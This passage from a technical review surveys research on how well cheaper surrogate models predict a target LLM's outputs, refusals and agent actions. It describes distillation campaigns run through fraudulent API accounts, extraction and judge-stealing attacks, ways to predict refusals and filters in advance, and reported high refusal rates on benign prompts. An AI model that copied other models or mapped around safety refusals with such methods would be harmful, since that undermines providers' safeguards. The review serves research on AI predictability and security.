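| Llama 1B, 8B | GSM8K (grade-school math) | 12.7% | 14.0% |

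Most of the agreement between the student and the teacher existed before distillation. Distillation raised agreement by about ten points on the simple arithmetic and by very little on the harder questions.

Even the ten-point rise in agreement may be only weak evidence of copying. On MultiArith, the Qwen teacher was right 96% of the time and the student without distillation 76%, so they had to agree on at least 72% of the problems. They agreed on 73.7%. After distillation, the student was right on 86% to 91% of the problems, depending on the method, so the two had to agree on at least 82% to 87%. They agreed on 84.7%, which is within that range. The student seems to have become better at arithmetic without becoming much more like this teacher. On AddSub, agreement rose slightly more than accuracy did, so the student may also have picked up some of the teacher's mistakes.

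On most tests, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. The only significant correlations, on two sets of math problems, were negative. The best-performing student may therefore not be the most faithful surrogate.

### What happens to the target's uncertainty

Ideally, a surrogate would also be unsure where the target is. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) tested this by distilling GPT-2, an early language model, into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions.

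Distillation usually records one sampled answer from the teacher per question. Students trained this way gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher did, and the variation in their answers was only weakly related to the variation in the teacher's (R² = 0.07). Recording five answers per question raised R² to between 0.14 and 0.15, depending on how the researchers combined them. Direct fine-tuning without distillation also gave 0.15, so even five answers didn't transfer much of the teacher's uncertainty.

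The narrowing did not appear in another experiment, in which Cui and Pei gave 20 students identical starting weights and identical recorded answers. The students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, though the students closely resembled one another. Small random changes to the starting weights made students noticeably less like the teacher and each other. All these results come from very small models, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning, not whether they amounted to the same decision.

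A surrogate with a narrower range of answers than its target can be good for predicting single choices and useless for estimating how often a rare one occurs. Suppose the target rejects a certain kind of offer 30% of the time. A copy that always accepts matches 70% of the target's choices, which is the noise ceiling, but predicts a rejection rate of zero. A copy that rejects a random 30% of these offers gets the rate right but matches only 58% of the target's choices.

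### Copies made through an API

The largest known efforts to copy frontier models targeted their abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. They concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric.

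The campaigns show that data collection on this scale is possible, but Anthropic reports no figure for how often the resulting models make the same choices as Claude. A company that wants a good coding model has no reason to care whether the model shares Claude's habits. A copy can also become outdated quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

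*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured fidelity on a much smaller scale. It compared six ways of copying Llama-3.3-70B into the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each method could use 1,000 queries and received only text. The copies got between 56% and 61% of test questions right.

The researchers measured fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings. In the rescaled version they used, identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The copies scored between 0.07 and 0.35. Two of them had almost the same accuracy, 61.1% and 61.05%, but fidelity scores of 0.337 and 0.073. The copy with the highest fidelity score ranked only fourth in accuracy.

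More data didn't reliably improve fidelity. Two of the four methods tested had much lower fidelity with 10,000 queries than with 100, although their accuracy held up.

A text-similarity score doesn't measure whether two answers make the same choice. "I can accept $5,000" and "I can't accept $5,000" are nearly identical text but opposite choices, while a one-word "no" and a polite paragraph declining the offer are the same choice in very different words. In math tests by Ramesh and colleagues, one student followed its teacher's steps closely but computed 28 × 4 as 56 instead of 112, so its text scored high on similarity even though its answer was wrong. Another student took entirely different steps and reached the same answer as the teacher.

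Liu and colleagues' copy with a fidelity score of 0.073 might therefore match the target's decisions as often as the other copies do. It learned from bare answers instead of the target's full responses, which probably explains why its texts looked so different from the target's.

### Copies of judges

The most relevant evidence comes from models whose output is a choice. Developers often use a language model as a judge, which scores other models' answers or picks the better of two. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with one to two billion parameters to copy four such judges, then compared the copies' verdicts with the judges'. The ranges in the table cover two copies and two sets of questions.

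| Judge | Same score from 1 to 10 | Score within one point | Same choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31–38% | 48–61% | 74–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31–45% | 53–67% | 74–81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28–39% | 55–67% | 81–86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45–54% | 59–73% | 84–87% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 73.3% for scores counts every score within one point as correct. The best exact-match rate was 54%. The copies' scores for GPT-5.4 were off by 1.6 to 2.4 points on average, a large error on a ten-point scale. Some of the mismatches are probably noise, since a judge may give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next.

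The copies did much better at choosing between two answers, where guessing would be right about half the time. Ignoring ties, 76% agreement corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.52 if GPT-5.4 prefers each position equally often and the copy errs equally often in both directions.

Judges are not fully consistent themselves. Sun and colleagues compared each judge's direct choice between two answers with the choice implied by the scores it had given them separately. The two matched 88.7% of the time on average. The best copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted the original's choices 87% of the time, about as well as a typical judge's scores predict its own choices.

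A copy can also do badly because of how it was trained. Copies trained in the ordinary way on randomly selected examples matched only 42% to 70% of GPT-5.4's choices between two answers, so a low match rate from one method doesn't show that a target is hard to predict.

The copies matched GPT-5.4's choices much more often, 86% to 89% of the time, when it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and they trained on that reasoning too. Even ordinary training reached 83% to 88% in this setting. Matches on exact scores hardly improved, at 33% to 39%. The reasoning may have taught the copies what the judge looks for, or GPT-5.4 may be more predictable when it reasons first. Either way, small models could still predict most of its choices when it reasoned in writing. This might be harder if each verdict depended on a long calculation, which judging everyday answers may not require. Frontier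 developers also usually hide the full reasoning from customers.

A copy of GPT-5.4 trained on just 0.5% of the available questions matched more than 70% of GPT-5.4's choices between two answers, and training on more questions increased agreement further. Sun and colleagues also tried copies with up to 32 billion parameters. Agreement on scores generally kept rising with size, but agreement on choices between two answers improved little beyond 4 billion parameters.

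These results suggest that an outsider can predict many of a model's choices at low cost, at least when each choice is a single decision between two options. They are weaker evidence about agents that make a long series of choices.

### Equally faithful copies that disagree

Two copies can match the target equally often and still disagree with each other, because they can differ from it on different inputs. If each matches the target on 93% of inputs, they can disagree on up to 14%.

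*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) studied this with small classifiers. One of the models copied was a version of BERT, an early language model, that labels financial news as positive or negative. The researchers trained a second BERT to copy it, then made thousands of variants of the copy by switching off a random 1% to 10% of the signals inside it. The variants gave the same label as the original on 92% to 94% of texts.

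When 1% to 3% of the signals were switched off, at least one variant disagreed with the original copy on 14% to 32% of the texts. When more were switched off, this share rose to as much as 87%, while agreement with the target barely fell.

Those percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a text counts if even one of the 500 variants gives a different answer. In the researchers' chest X-ray experiment, the variants matched the target about 96% of the time, and none differed from the original copy on more than 4.4% of the images. Yet for 30% to 74% of the images, at least one variant gave a different answer. Replacing one copy with another would change few predictions, but which ones changed would depend on the copy.

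An average agreement of 90% can hide differences that matter most when a prediction affects a particular person. In a task that predicts people's income from census data, copies that agreed with the original model about equally often differed in how large a gap their predictions showed between Black and white people.

Baltz and colleagues made all their variants for each target and method from a single copy, and they expect copies with other architectures to differ more. Cui and Pei's experiments also suggest this, since their small language models diverged after slight changes to their starting weights.

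Someone could also train several copies, accept their prediction when they all agree, and run the target when they don't. The extra copies need more training but no new answers from the target. Copies trained on the same answers may make the same mistakes, so someone would still have to run the target on a sample of the cases where they all agree to measure how often the copies are wrong.

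## Can refusals be predicted from the prompt?

Refusal seems to be one of the easier choices to predict. There are only two options, and a refusal often comes in the first few words of the response. Developers also train models to refuse certain kinds of request, so a surrogate should have a pattern to learn.

Recognizing a refusal, however, is a different task from predicting one. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues write both tasks as functions of the system prompt S (the developer's standing instructions), the user's input I and the model's output O:

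$$r(S, I, O) \to \{0, 1\} \qquad\qquad \hat{r}(S, I) \to \{0, 1\}$$

The function r takes the reply as input and outputs 1 if it is a refusal. The function r̂ takes only the prompt, so only r̂ could save the cost of running the target. But the paper defines r̂ as indicating whether the model should refuse, which calls for moral judgment. A surrogate has to predict whether a particular target will refuse, whether or not it should.

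### An early test on ChatGPT

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tried both tasks on ChatGPT:

1. They collected ChatGPT's replies to 1,706 prompts and labeled them by hand as compliance or refusal.
2. They trained BERT to recognize refusals from the replies. It was right 96.5% of the time.
3. They used this classifier to label ChatGPT's replies to 10,000 questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site.
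4. They trained another BERT to predict those labels from the questions alone, and tested it on 985 questions whose replies they had labeled by hand. It was right 75.9% of the time.

The second figure is only modestly better than the base rate. About 400 of the test questions were sincere and 600 were "insincere", meaning they were intended to shock or to state an opinion. ChatGPT answered 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, so always guessing that it would answer is right about 69% of the time. The predictor removed only about a fifth of the remaining errors. A much simpler model that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, at 73.9%. In that model, names of controversial politicians, plural names of groups and words like "stupid" predicted a refusal, while "what are" predicted an answer.

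Mistakes in the training labels probably caused some of the errors, and Reuter and Schulze doubt that they had reached the noise ceiling.

### What counts as a refusal

Many replies fall between an answer and a refusal. Reuter and Schulze counted a reply as a refusal if it answered a more acceptable question instead, disputed the question's premise, or gave an answer and then disavowed it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "partial refusal" for an answer with a disclaimer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond to biology research prompts, uses "partial compliance" for an answer that leaves things out and adds caveats.

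A model's measured refusal rate can depend on whether partial answers count as refusals. On the riskiest prompts in RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the time and partly complied another 64%, so its refusal rate is either 17% or 81%.

People also disagree about how to label individual replies. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 90.5% of 200 replies from 32 models. If each independently mislabeled 5% of the replies, they would agree at about this rate, and even a perfect predictor would match either one's labels only 95% of the time.

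Automatic labels vary in accuracy. GPT-4o matched the annotators' consensus on 94.0% of the same replies. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a search for phrases such as "I'm unable to" matched the majority of three human labelers on only 80.0% of replies and overcounted refusals. Phrase lists probably worked better on older models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons.

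### Predicting from the first token

Since Reuter and Schulze's experiment, nobody seems to have published a prompt-only refusal predictor for a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest work, *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) ran the target model for a single token. They recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens and compared them with those for other chats in a set of about 3,000. Their classifier sorted the chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and everything else with 97.4% accuracy for GPT-4o and 97.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

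However, the labels came from each prompt's source, not the models' responses. Every request from AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, counted as a refusal, and everyday instructions counted as answers. The result shows that the first token distinguishes blatantly harmful requests from ordinary ones, which is much easier than predicting borderline refusals.

Some everyday instructions were still refused, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below it. Von Recum and colleagues call these "cannot" refusals, as opposed to "should not" refusals, and a predictor that detects only harmful requests would miss them.

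*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used labels from actual replies and found that the probability of Llama-3.2-3B beginning with "I can't" predicted its refusals with an AUC of 0.764. The full set of first-token probabilities might do better, since this result comes from a small model and a single phrase, but it is a more realistic guide than 97%.

Models that reason before answering pose a further problem, because their first token is part of the reasoning. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty reasoning section to make two such models answer immediately, but a model may decide differently after reasoning.

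### Models that predict their own refusals

Testing how well models predict their own refusals gives an idea of what accuracy is possible. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm, each in three wordings. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each request, then received it in a fresh conversation.

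Gondil separates how well a model distinguishes the two outcomes from its tendency to predict refusal. With H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate, the two measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means that the model predicts refusal too readily. Solving for the rates gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. For Claude Sonnet 4, d′ = 3.51 and c = −0.42, so it predicted 98.5% of its refusals and gave a false alarm for 9.1% of the requests it answered.

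The table gives these rates and the accuracy on "mixed" requests, which the model refused in some wordings and answered in others. It lists accuracy separately for the mixed requests the model mostly answered and those it mostly refused.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on mixed requests | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8%, 78.8% | 90% | 3% | 0.88 |
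| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0%, 75.0% | 99% | 9% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0%, 69.1% | 85% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6%, 66.7% | 99% | unclear | unclear |

The two Claude models have almost the same J. Sonnet 4.5 is more accurate because it has a lower false-alarm rate, which affects accuracy more than the rate of missed refusals does, since the models answered most of the requests. Llama's published figures are hard to reconcile because its d′ and c imply a false-alarm rate of 22%, but it wrongly predicted refusal for 31% of the requests it consistently answered.

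Accuracy drops on mixed requests partly because knowing a model's usual response isn't enough to predict every reply. If a model refuses one wording out of three, always predicting an answer is right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well as someone who knew only whether it usually answered or refused each request, and the Claude models did somewhat better. With one reply to each of three wordings, a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so Gondil's finding that almost no requests had a rate between 40% and 60% is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that models are rarely undecided.

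These results provide little evidence about privileged access, because no outsider made the same predictions, and one might have done just as well. The models refused 0.3% of the requests at the middle level of harm and 57% at the next level up. If they answered everything at the two safest levels and refused everything at the worst, someone who knew only the level of each request would predict correctly about 93% of the time.

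The figures above count partial refusals as refusals, and the results depend on that choice. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's fell only from 80.0% to 79.7%, which put Llama ahead. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline one part of a request and help with another, but Llama usually refuses or answers the whole request. Much of the apparent difference in self-knowledge may therefore come from how the models refuse.

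### Why a general harmfulness classifier isn't enough

A single classifier that rates how harmful a prompt is can't predict refusals for every target model, because models refuse the same prompts at very different rates. For RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same task with a benign, borderline or dual-use protein (useful for both research and harm). Strict refusal rates, which leave out partial compliance, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

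Those two models must have responded differently at least 94.5% of the time. A predictor that makes the same predictions for both can therefore be right at most 53% of the time, averaged across the two models.

Now suppose a classifier identifies every benign and every dual-use prompt correctly, and predicts refusal only for the dual-use ones. The published refusal rates determine how accurate it would be for each target:

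| Target | Refuses benign prompts | Refuses dual-use prompts | Accuracy of the classifier | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 89% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 62% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 52% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 50% | 99.8% |

For four of the six targets, this classifier would do worse than the base rate, even though it never makes a mistake about harm.

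Models differ in which prompts they refuse, so keeping the general harm score and choosing a separate cutoff for each target would correct only the overall refusal rate. Three of the Claude models refused 47% to 48% of prompts about writing bioinformatics scripts, a lower rate than for design tasks. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the scripting prompts but 57% of those about predicting a protein's structure. *DeflectBench* (2026), which asks models to produce fallacious arguments, reports a correlation of 0.68 between the refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 across prompts, and correlations close to zero for every other pair of models.

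Providers' policies on protein design differ unusually sharply. On a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts, eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the time, so a general classifier would predict those eight models' refusals well. Three others refused only about 1% of the time.

A predictor also needs to know the system prompt. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on five of the models. The Claude models' refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points, but the other three models' rates varied by 27 to 87 points, mainly because one of the prompts included an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Outsiders usually can't see the system prompt of someone else's product.

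### Refusals that vary between samples

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary between runs by giving four small open models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, at several temperatures. Another model labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

For each prompt, Larsen calculated the share of the 20 replies with the most common label. The average of this share estimates the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. For Gemma 3 12B the ceiling was 96.5% and 78.5% of the replies were refusals, so a predictor could beat always guessing refusal by at most 18 points. For Qwen3-8B the ceiling was 93.8% and the refusal rate 92.5%, so the possible gain was only 1.3 points. High accuracy on a set of only harmful prompts is therefore weak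 evidence that a predictor can tell which prompts a model will refuse.

Part of the variation came from the labelling, since the two judge models Larsen compared agreed on only 89.1% of replies. The rest was concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 80% of the replies shared a label, but this never happened with requests about self-harm. A simple classifier using features such as prompt length predicted which prompts would be unstable, with an AUC of 0.73. An outsider can therefore tell to some extent which of its predictions will be unreliable.

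Frontier models can be far more consistent. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 paired replies. If either model's refusals had varied much from run to run, the two would have differed more often.

### New versions and separate filters

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 made the same decision on all 141 prompts, going by the majority of five replies to each, so a predictor fitted to Opus 4.5 would have worked equally well on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts than Opus 4.6 and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. A predictor that perfectly matched the earlier models' decisions would be right about Opus 4.7 on 84% of all the prompts, but on only 26 of the 47 benign ones.

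The version numbers did not indicate this, but rerunning a small sample of prompts would probably have revealed it. If a new version changes its decision on 16% of prompts, a random sample of 20 will include at least one changed decision 97% of the time.

Some refusals may come from a provider's separate filters rather than from the model. These filters can block a request before it reaches the model or block the model's response afterwards. All of the Claude models' refusals of the 15 clearly harmful prompts came back as blocked content. In the main test, the judges gave "safety policy" as the reason for 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to the whole service that customers use, not necessarily to the model's weights.

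*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a probable case of such filtering. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes returned an empty reply, marked as a cybersecurity refusal, to harmless lists of digits. One set of forty digits drew no refusals when written compactly, but drew them 44% of the time when written with spaces between the digits. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the decision depended on the prompt alone. The researchers saw no refusals when they ran four sets of prompts in a later check.

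A separate filter weakens the case for self-prediction, because neither the model nor a closely related one has special access to a filter outside the model's weights. A surrogate trained on the service's recorded responses has an advantage because it learns the combined behavior of model and filter, but its training data become outdated when either one changes. Filters can also block the predictor. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* used Claude Opus 4.8 to label refusals, and the provider's filter stopped it from labeling five examples. Anyone who uses a frontier model to predict refusals may likewise get no prediction for some of the most sensitive prompts.

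## Can an agent's next action be predicted, and for how many steps?

Whether to refuse is a single choice between two options, but an agent makes dozens of choices in a row. Much of the evidence on whether a cheaper model can predict these choices comes from work meant only to make agents faster.

### Why engineers run a predictor beside an agent

Agents spend a lot of time waiting. A customer-service agent that looks up an order has to wait for the database and read the result before it starts working out what to do next. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) gives typical times of 5 to 30 minutes for a research report and an hour for a game of chess between two models.

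A speculator makes use of the waiting time:

1. While the current step is still running, the speculator guesses how it will turn out, for example which chess move the slow model will choose.
2. The system starts the next step as if the guess were right.
3. When the real result arrives, the system compares it with the guess.
4. If they match, the next step is already under way. If not, the system throws the extra work away and carries on as usual.

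The agent takes the same actions it would have taken without the speculator, only sooner. Each comparison in step 3 also tests the speculator's prediction, so the hit rates engineers report measure how predictable agents are.

Carrying out a predicted action early is safe only if a wrong guess has no lasting effects. Searching the web or reading a customer's record does no harm, but placing an order or deleting a file might. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that hides the effects of a predicted action until the main agent issues the same action.

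The time saved follows from the accuracy p. Suppose all steps take equally long and the speculator answers instantly. After a correct guess, two steps take the time of one, so the agent completes 1 + p steps on average in the time it used to need for one. The share of time saved is

$$1 - \frac{1}{1+p} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

Even a perfect speculator would therefore save only half the time, because this basic version never looks more than one step ahead.

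### Accuracy in chess, shopping and search

Ye and colleagues tested the method in three settings where the slower model has the final say.

| Setting | What the speculator predicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The other player's next move, with three guesses | 54.7% |
| Online shop | The customer's next message and the database calls it will require | 22–38% |
| Questions answered from Wikipedia | What a lookup will return and the agent's next lookup, with up to three guesses | up to 46% |

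In chess, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort guessed the moves that GPT-5 chose at high effort. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so three random guesses would include the chosen move about a tenth of the time. The test covered five runs of 30 steps, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

Speculation reduced the running time of the chess games by 19.5%. An instant speculator with the same accuracy would have reduced it by 35%, but GPT-5 takes some time to guess even at low effort, and a correct guess saves little time when the next position is easy.

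Speculating probably didn't save money. When a step's result isn't ready, the system pays for that step and for up to three versions of the next one. If the guesses all differ and the speculator is instant, the system makes four calls for every 1.547 steps and uses 2.6 times the usual number of tokens. Pursuing only the guesses that seemed more likely right than wrong reduced the extra cost.

The shop results depend on predicting both the customer's requests and the agent's actions. A language model plays the customer, who might ask to return a lamp or to change an address, and the agent's database calls depend on the request. Some of the errors are therefore failures to predict the customer. Stronger speculators did better, and pairs of models did better than single ones.

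### Agents that predict their own next step

For chess, Ye and colleagues found that predictions were most accurate when the speculator was the same model as the player, given a different prompt. Later work has the agent predict its own actions. *SPORK* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, when forced to name a tool at the start of its response, usually names the one it goes on to use. This fits the finding by Esakkiraja and colleagues that a model's activations can reveal a tool call before the model has written any reasoning.

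*Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and An, 2026) trained small agents to predict their own next tool call from an unfinished run. The training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's first guess from 44.1% to 61.2%, and that of the newer Qwen3.5-4B from 48.9% to 66.3%.

These are among the highest accuracies for agents' actions, but they are weak evidence of privileged access. Stronger evidence would require comparing the agent with an outsider trained on the same runs, as Binder and colleagues did for short answers. Ji and colleagues also kept training the agent during the experiment, which may have made its behavior easier to predict.

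### A speculator that remembers earlier runs

Speculators usually treat each task as if it were their first. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, gave GPT-4.1-mini a record of the target agent's earlier runs. The targets were GPT-5-mini on the two website benchmarks and GPT-5.4 on the other four. The memory has three parts:

- A transition table counts how often one type of action follows another, and how often the runs in which it did so succeeded. In customer service, for example, looking up a user is often followed by retrieving an order.
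- An episodic memory stores stretches of earlier runs with all their details. The speculator receives the ones most similar to the current situation as examples, and some versions also store its own past mistakes.
- A confusion tracker records which action the speculator predicted and which one the agent took. Once the same mix-up has happened three times, the prompt tells the speculator to avoid it.

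A predicted action counted as correct only if its type and every parameter matched. Predicting that the agent will look up an order is useless to the system if the order number is wrong.

| Benchmark | What the speculator predicts | Without memory | With the best memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | Agent's action | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | Agent's action | 12.5% | 17.4% |
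| τ²-bench (customer service) | Environment's reply, then agent's action | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | Environment's reply, then agent's action | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | Environment's reply | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | Environment's reply | 17.6% | 33.8% |

The two largest gains, in ALFWorld and the planning puzzles, came from predicting what the simulated world would report after the agent's action, such as what is on a shelf. These gains therefore don't measure how predictable the agent is. The simulated world's reports follow fixed templates, which the speculator can learn from a record of earlier runs.

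The τ²-bench and HotpotQA percentages measure how often the speculator correctly predicted the agent's action before seeing the reply from the customer or Wikipedia. A predictor that saw the reply first would presumably do better, so these figures understate how predictable the agent's action is once the reply has arrived.

The strict matching rule also lowers scores on websites. An action can include the number the page happens to assign to a button, so a speculator that predicts which kind of button the agent will press but gets the number wrong scores zero. Li and colleagues name such numbers as a remaining limit on accuracy.

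Another limitation is that the scores on the website and customer-service benchmarks cover only actions that read information, because those are the only ones a system can safely start early. The scores leave out actions such as issuing a refund or canceling an order, which people would usually care more about predicting.

A more capable speculator was not always better. On τ²-bench with memory, GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest of three models, reached 30.3%, ahead of GPT-5.4-mini (24.2%) and GPT-4.1-mini (19.9%), but it came last on HotpotQA.

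The agent's actions were easier to predict in successful runs. With memory, accuracy on HotpotQA was 34.6% in successful runs and 18.5% in failed ones, and on WebArena it was 28.3% and 21.0%. Successful runs probably follow a standard routine, while an agent can fail in many ways. A speculator's average accuracy may therefore overstate how well it can predict an agent that is failing.

The researchers measured all of these accuracies on recorded runs. In a live test on HotpotQA, the speculator was right on 40.0% of 610 steps, but the agent ran only 1.05 times as fast, saving 892 of 19,024 seconds. A speculator can be worth running even at low accuracy because it costs so little. Li and colleagues put the break-even accuracy at about 5%, which would be far too low for a predictor used on its own.

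### From one step to many

After each guess, the agent's actual choice replaces it, so a speculator makes its next guess from what the agent has actually done so far. Someone predicting how a run will end before it starts gets no such corrections. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting n steps in a row right is pⁿ. At 55% per step, that is about 5% for five steps.

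| Accuracy per step | 5 steps right | 20 steps right | 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.08% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 55% | 5% | 0.0006% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

On average, a predictor with 55% accuracy gets p/(1 − p) = 1.2 steps right before its first mistake. It would need 96.6% accuracy per step to have an even chance of predicting 20 steps in a row, and 99.3% for 100 steps. The chess figure also depends on having three guesses per move. Following all three guesses at each move for five moves would mean tracking 3⁵ = 243 different games.

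Treating steps as independent is a simplification, and the real chance of predicting several in a row could be higher or lower. Suppose half the tasks are routine and the speculator gets 90% of their steps right, but only 20% in the other half. The average is still 55%, but the chance of predicting five steps in a row on a randomly chosen task is now about 30%, nearly all of it from the routine tasks. But after one mistake, the speculator must base its next guess on a step that never happened, which could make that guess less accurate than its usual 55%.

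Predicting the outcome can also be much easier than predicting the steps that lead to it. An agent may check a customer's address before or after checking the order, and the customer gets the same refund either way.

Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, built a system in which a model with 4 billion parameters runs several steps ahead of an agent with 27 billion, in an isolated copy of the environment. If the agent's next action matches the small model's first one, the system accepts the rest of the small model's steps without checking them against the agent's choices. Those steps can therefore follow a different route from the one the agent would have taken.

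On a set of telephone-support tasks from τ²-bench, this reduced running time by 18.6% compared with the agent alone, and overall accuracy stayed the same. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, it reduced running time by 44.9% but completed slightly fewer tasks. The small model could evidently replace the large one for short stretches once they had agreed on the first step, but success rates don't measure whether the large model would have taken the same steps.

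### Why a cloned agent drifts

One way to predict a whole run is to train a clone on recorded runs of the agent, which is called behavior cloning, and let the clone do the task. Its training data covers only situations that the agent gets into. Eventually the clone makes a mistake that the agent wouldn't have made, such as opening the wrong page. This may put it in a situation outside its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the situations it was trained on.

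Ross and colleagues worked out in 2011 how bad this can get. Suppose the clone departs from the target with probability ε at each step as long as it is in familiar situations. In the worst case, it never recovers, so a first mistake at step t makes all the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps in a run of length T is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

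The upper limit on the clone's expected number of wrong steps grows with the square of the run's length. With an error rate of 1% per step, the limit is about 13 wrong steps in a run of 50 and about 50 in a run of 100. If the clone returned to the target's path after each mistake, the expected number would be the error rate times the length, or half a step in a run of 50.

The standard remedy, DAgger, is to run the clone, query the target for the action it would have taken in the situations the clone reached, and add those answers to the training data. The limit then grows in proportion to T instead of T². This requires more calls to the target, and they can't all be made in advance because the situations the clone will reach aren't known until it runs.

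*Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) applied a version of this idea to agents that use websites. GPT-5.5 was the teacher, and the students were three open models, two of them with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In the paper's method, WebKD, the teacher reads a student's failed run, finds the first mistake and rewrites the student's reasoning and action at every step from there on. The student's original actions are kept during the rewriting, so each correction applies to a page the student visited. The teacher also imitates the student's writing style.

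The table shows the share of tasks each model completed on the version of the test websites used in training.

| Model | Untrained | Cloned on actions only | Cloned on actions and reasoning | Corrected with WebKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.0% | 9.7% | 29.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.6% | 12.3% | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 39.8% |

The teacher completed 70.9% of tasks. Clones trained on actions alone did badly, even though actions are what a predictor needs to get right. These agents see only the current page and their own earlier notes, so a clone that writes poor notes loses track of what it has done.

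A comparison on the 4B model separates the effect of training on the student's own situations from the effect of writing style. The student completed 17.5% of tasks when the teacher took over failed runs and finished them, so that the training data followed the teacher's path. It completed 33.0% when the teacher instead corrected the student's own steps in the teacher's usual style, and 41.1% when the corrections were written in the student's style. Most of the gain came from training on situations the student gets into, which is consistent with the drift argument. Much of WebKD's advantage also came from students learning to check their work and to get out of loops. Students can't learn to get out of loops from recordings of a teacher that rarely gets stuck.

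These students are still poor surrogates for GPT-5.5. The best student succeeded on 41.1% of the tasks and the teacher on 70.9%, so their outcomes matched on at most 70.2% of the tasks, and their actions could have matched far less often. Ishmam and Marino wanted to train capable students rather than faithful copies of the teacher, so they didn't measure how often a student chose the same action as the teacher.

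### Replacing the model in a simulation of 17 agents

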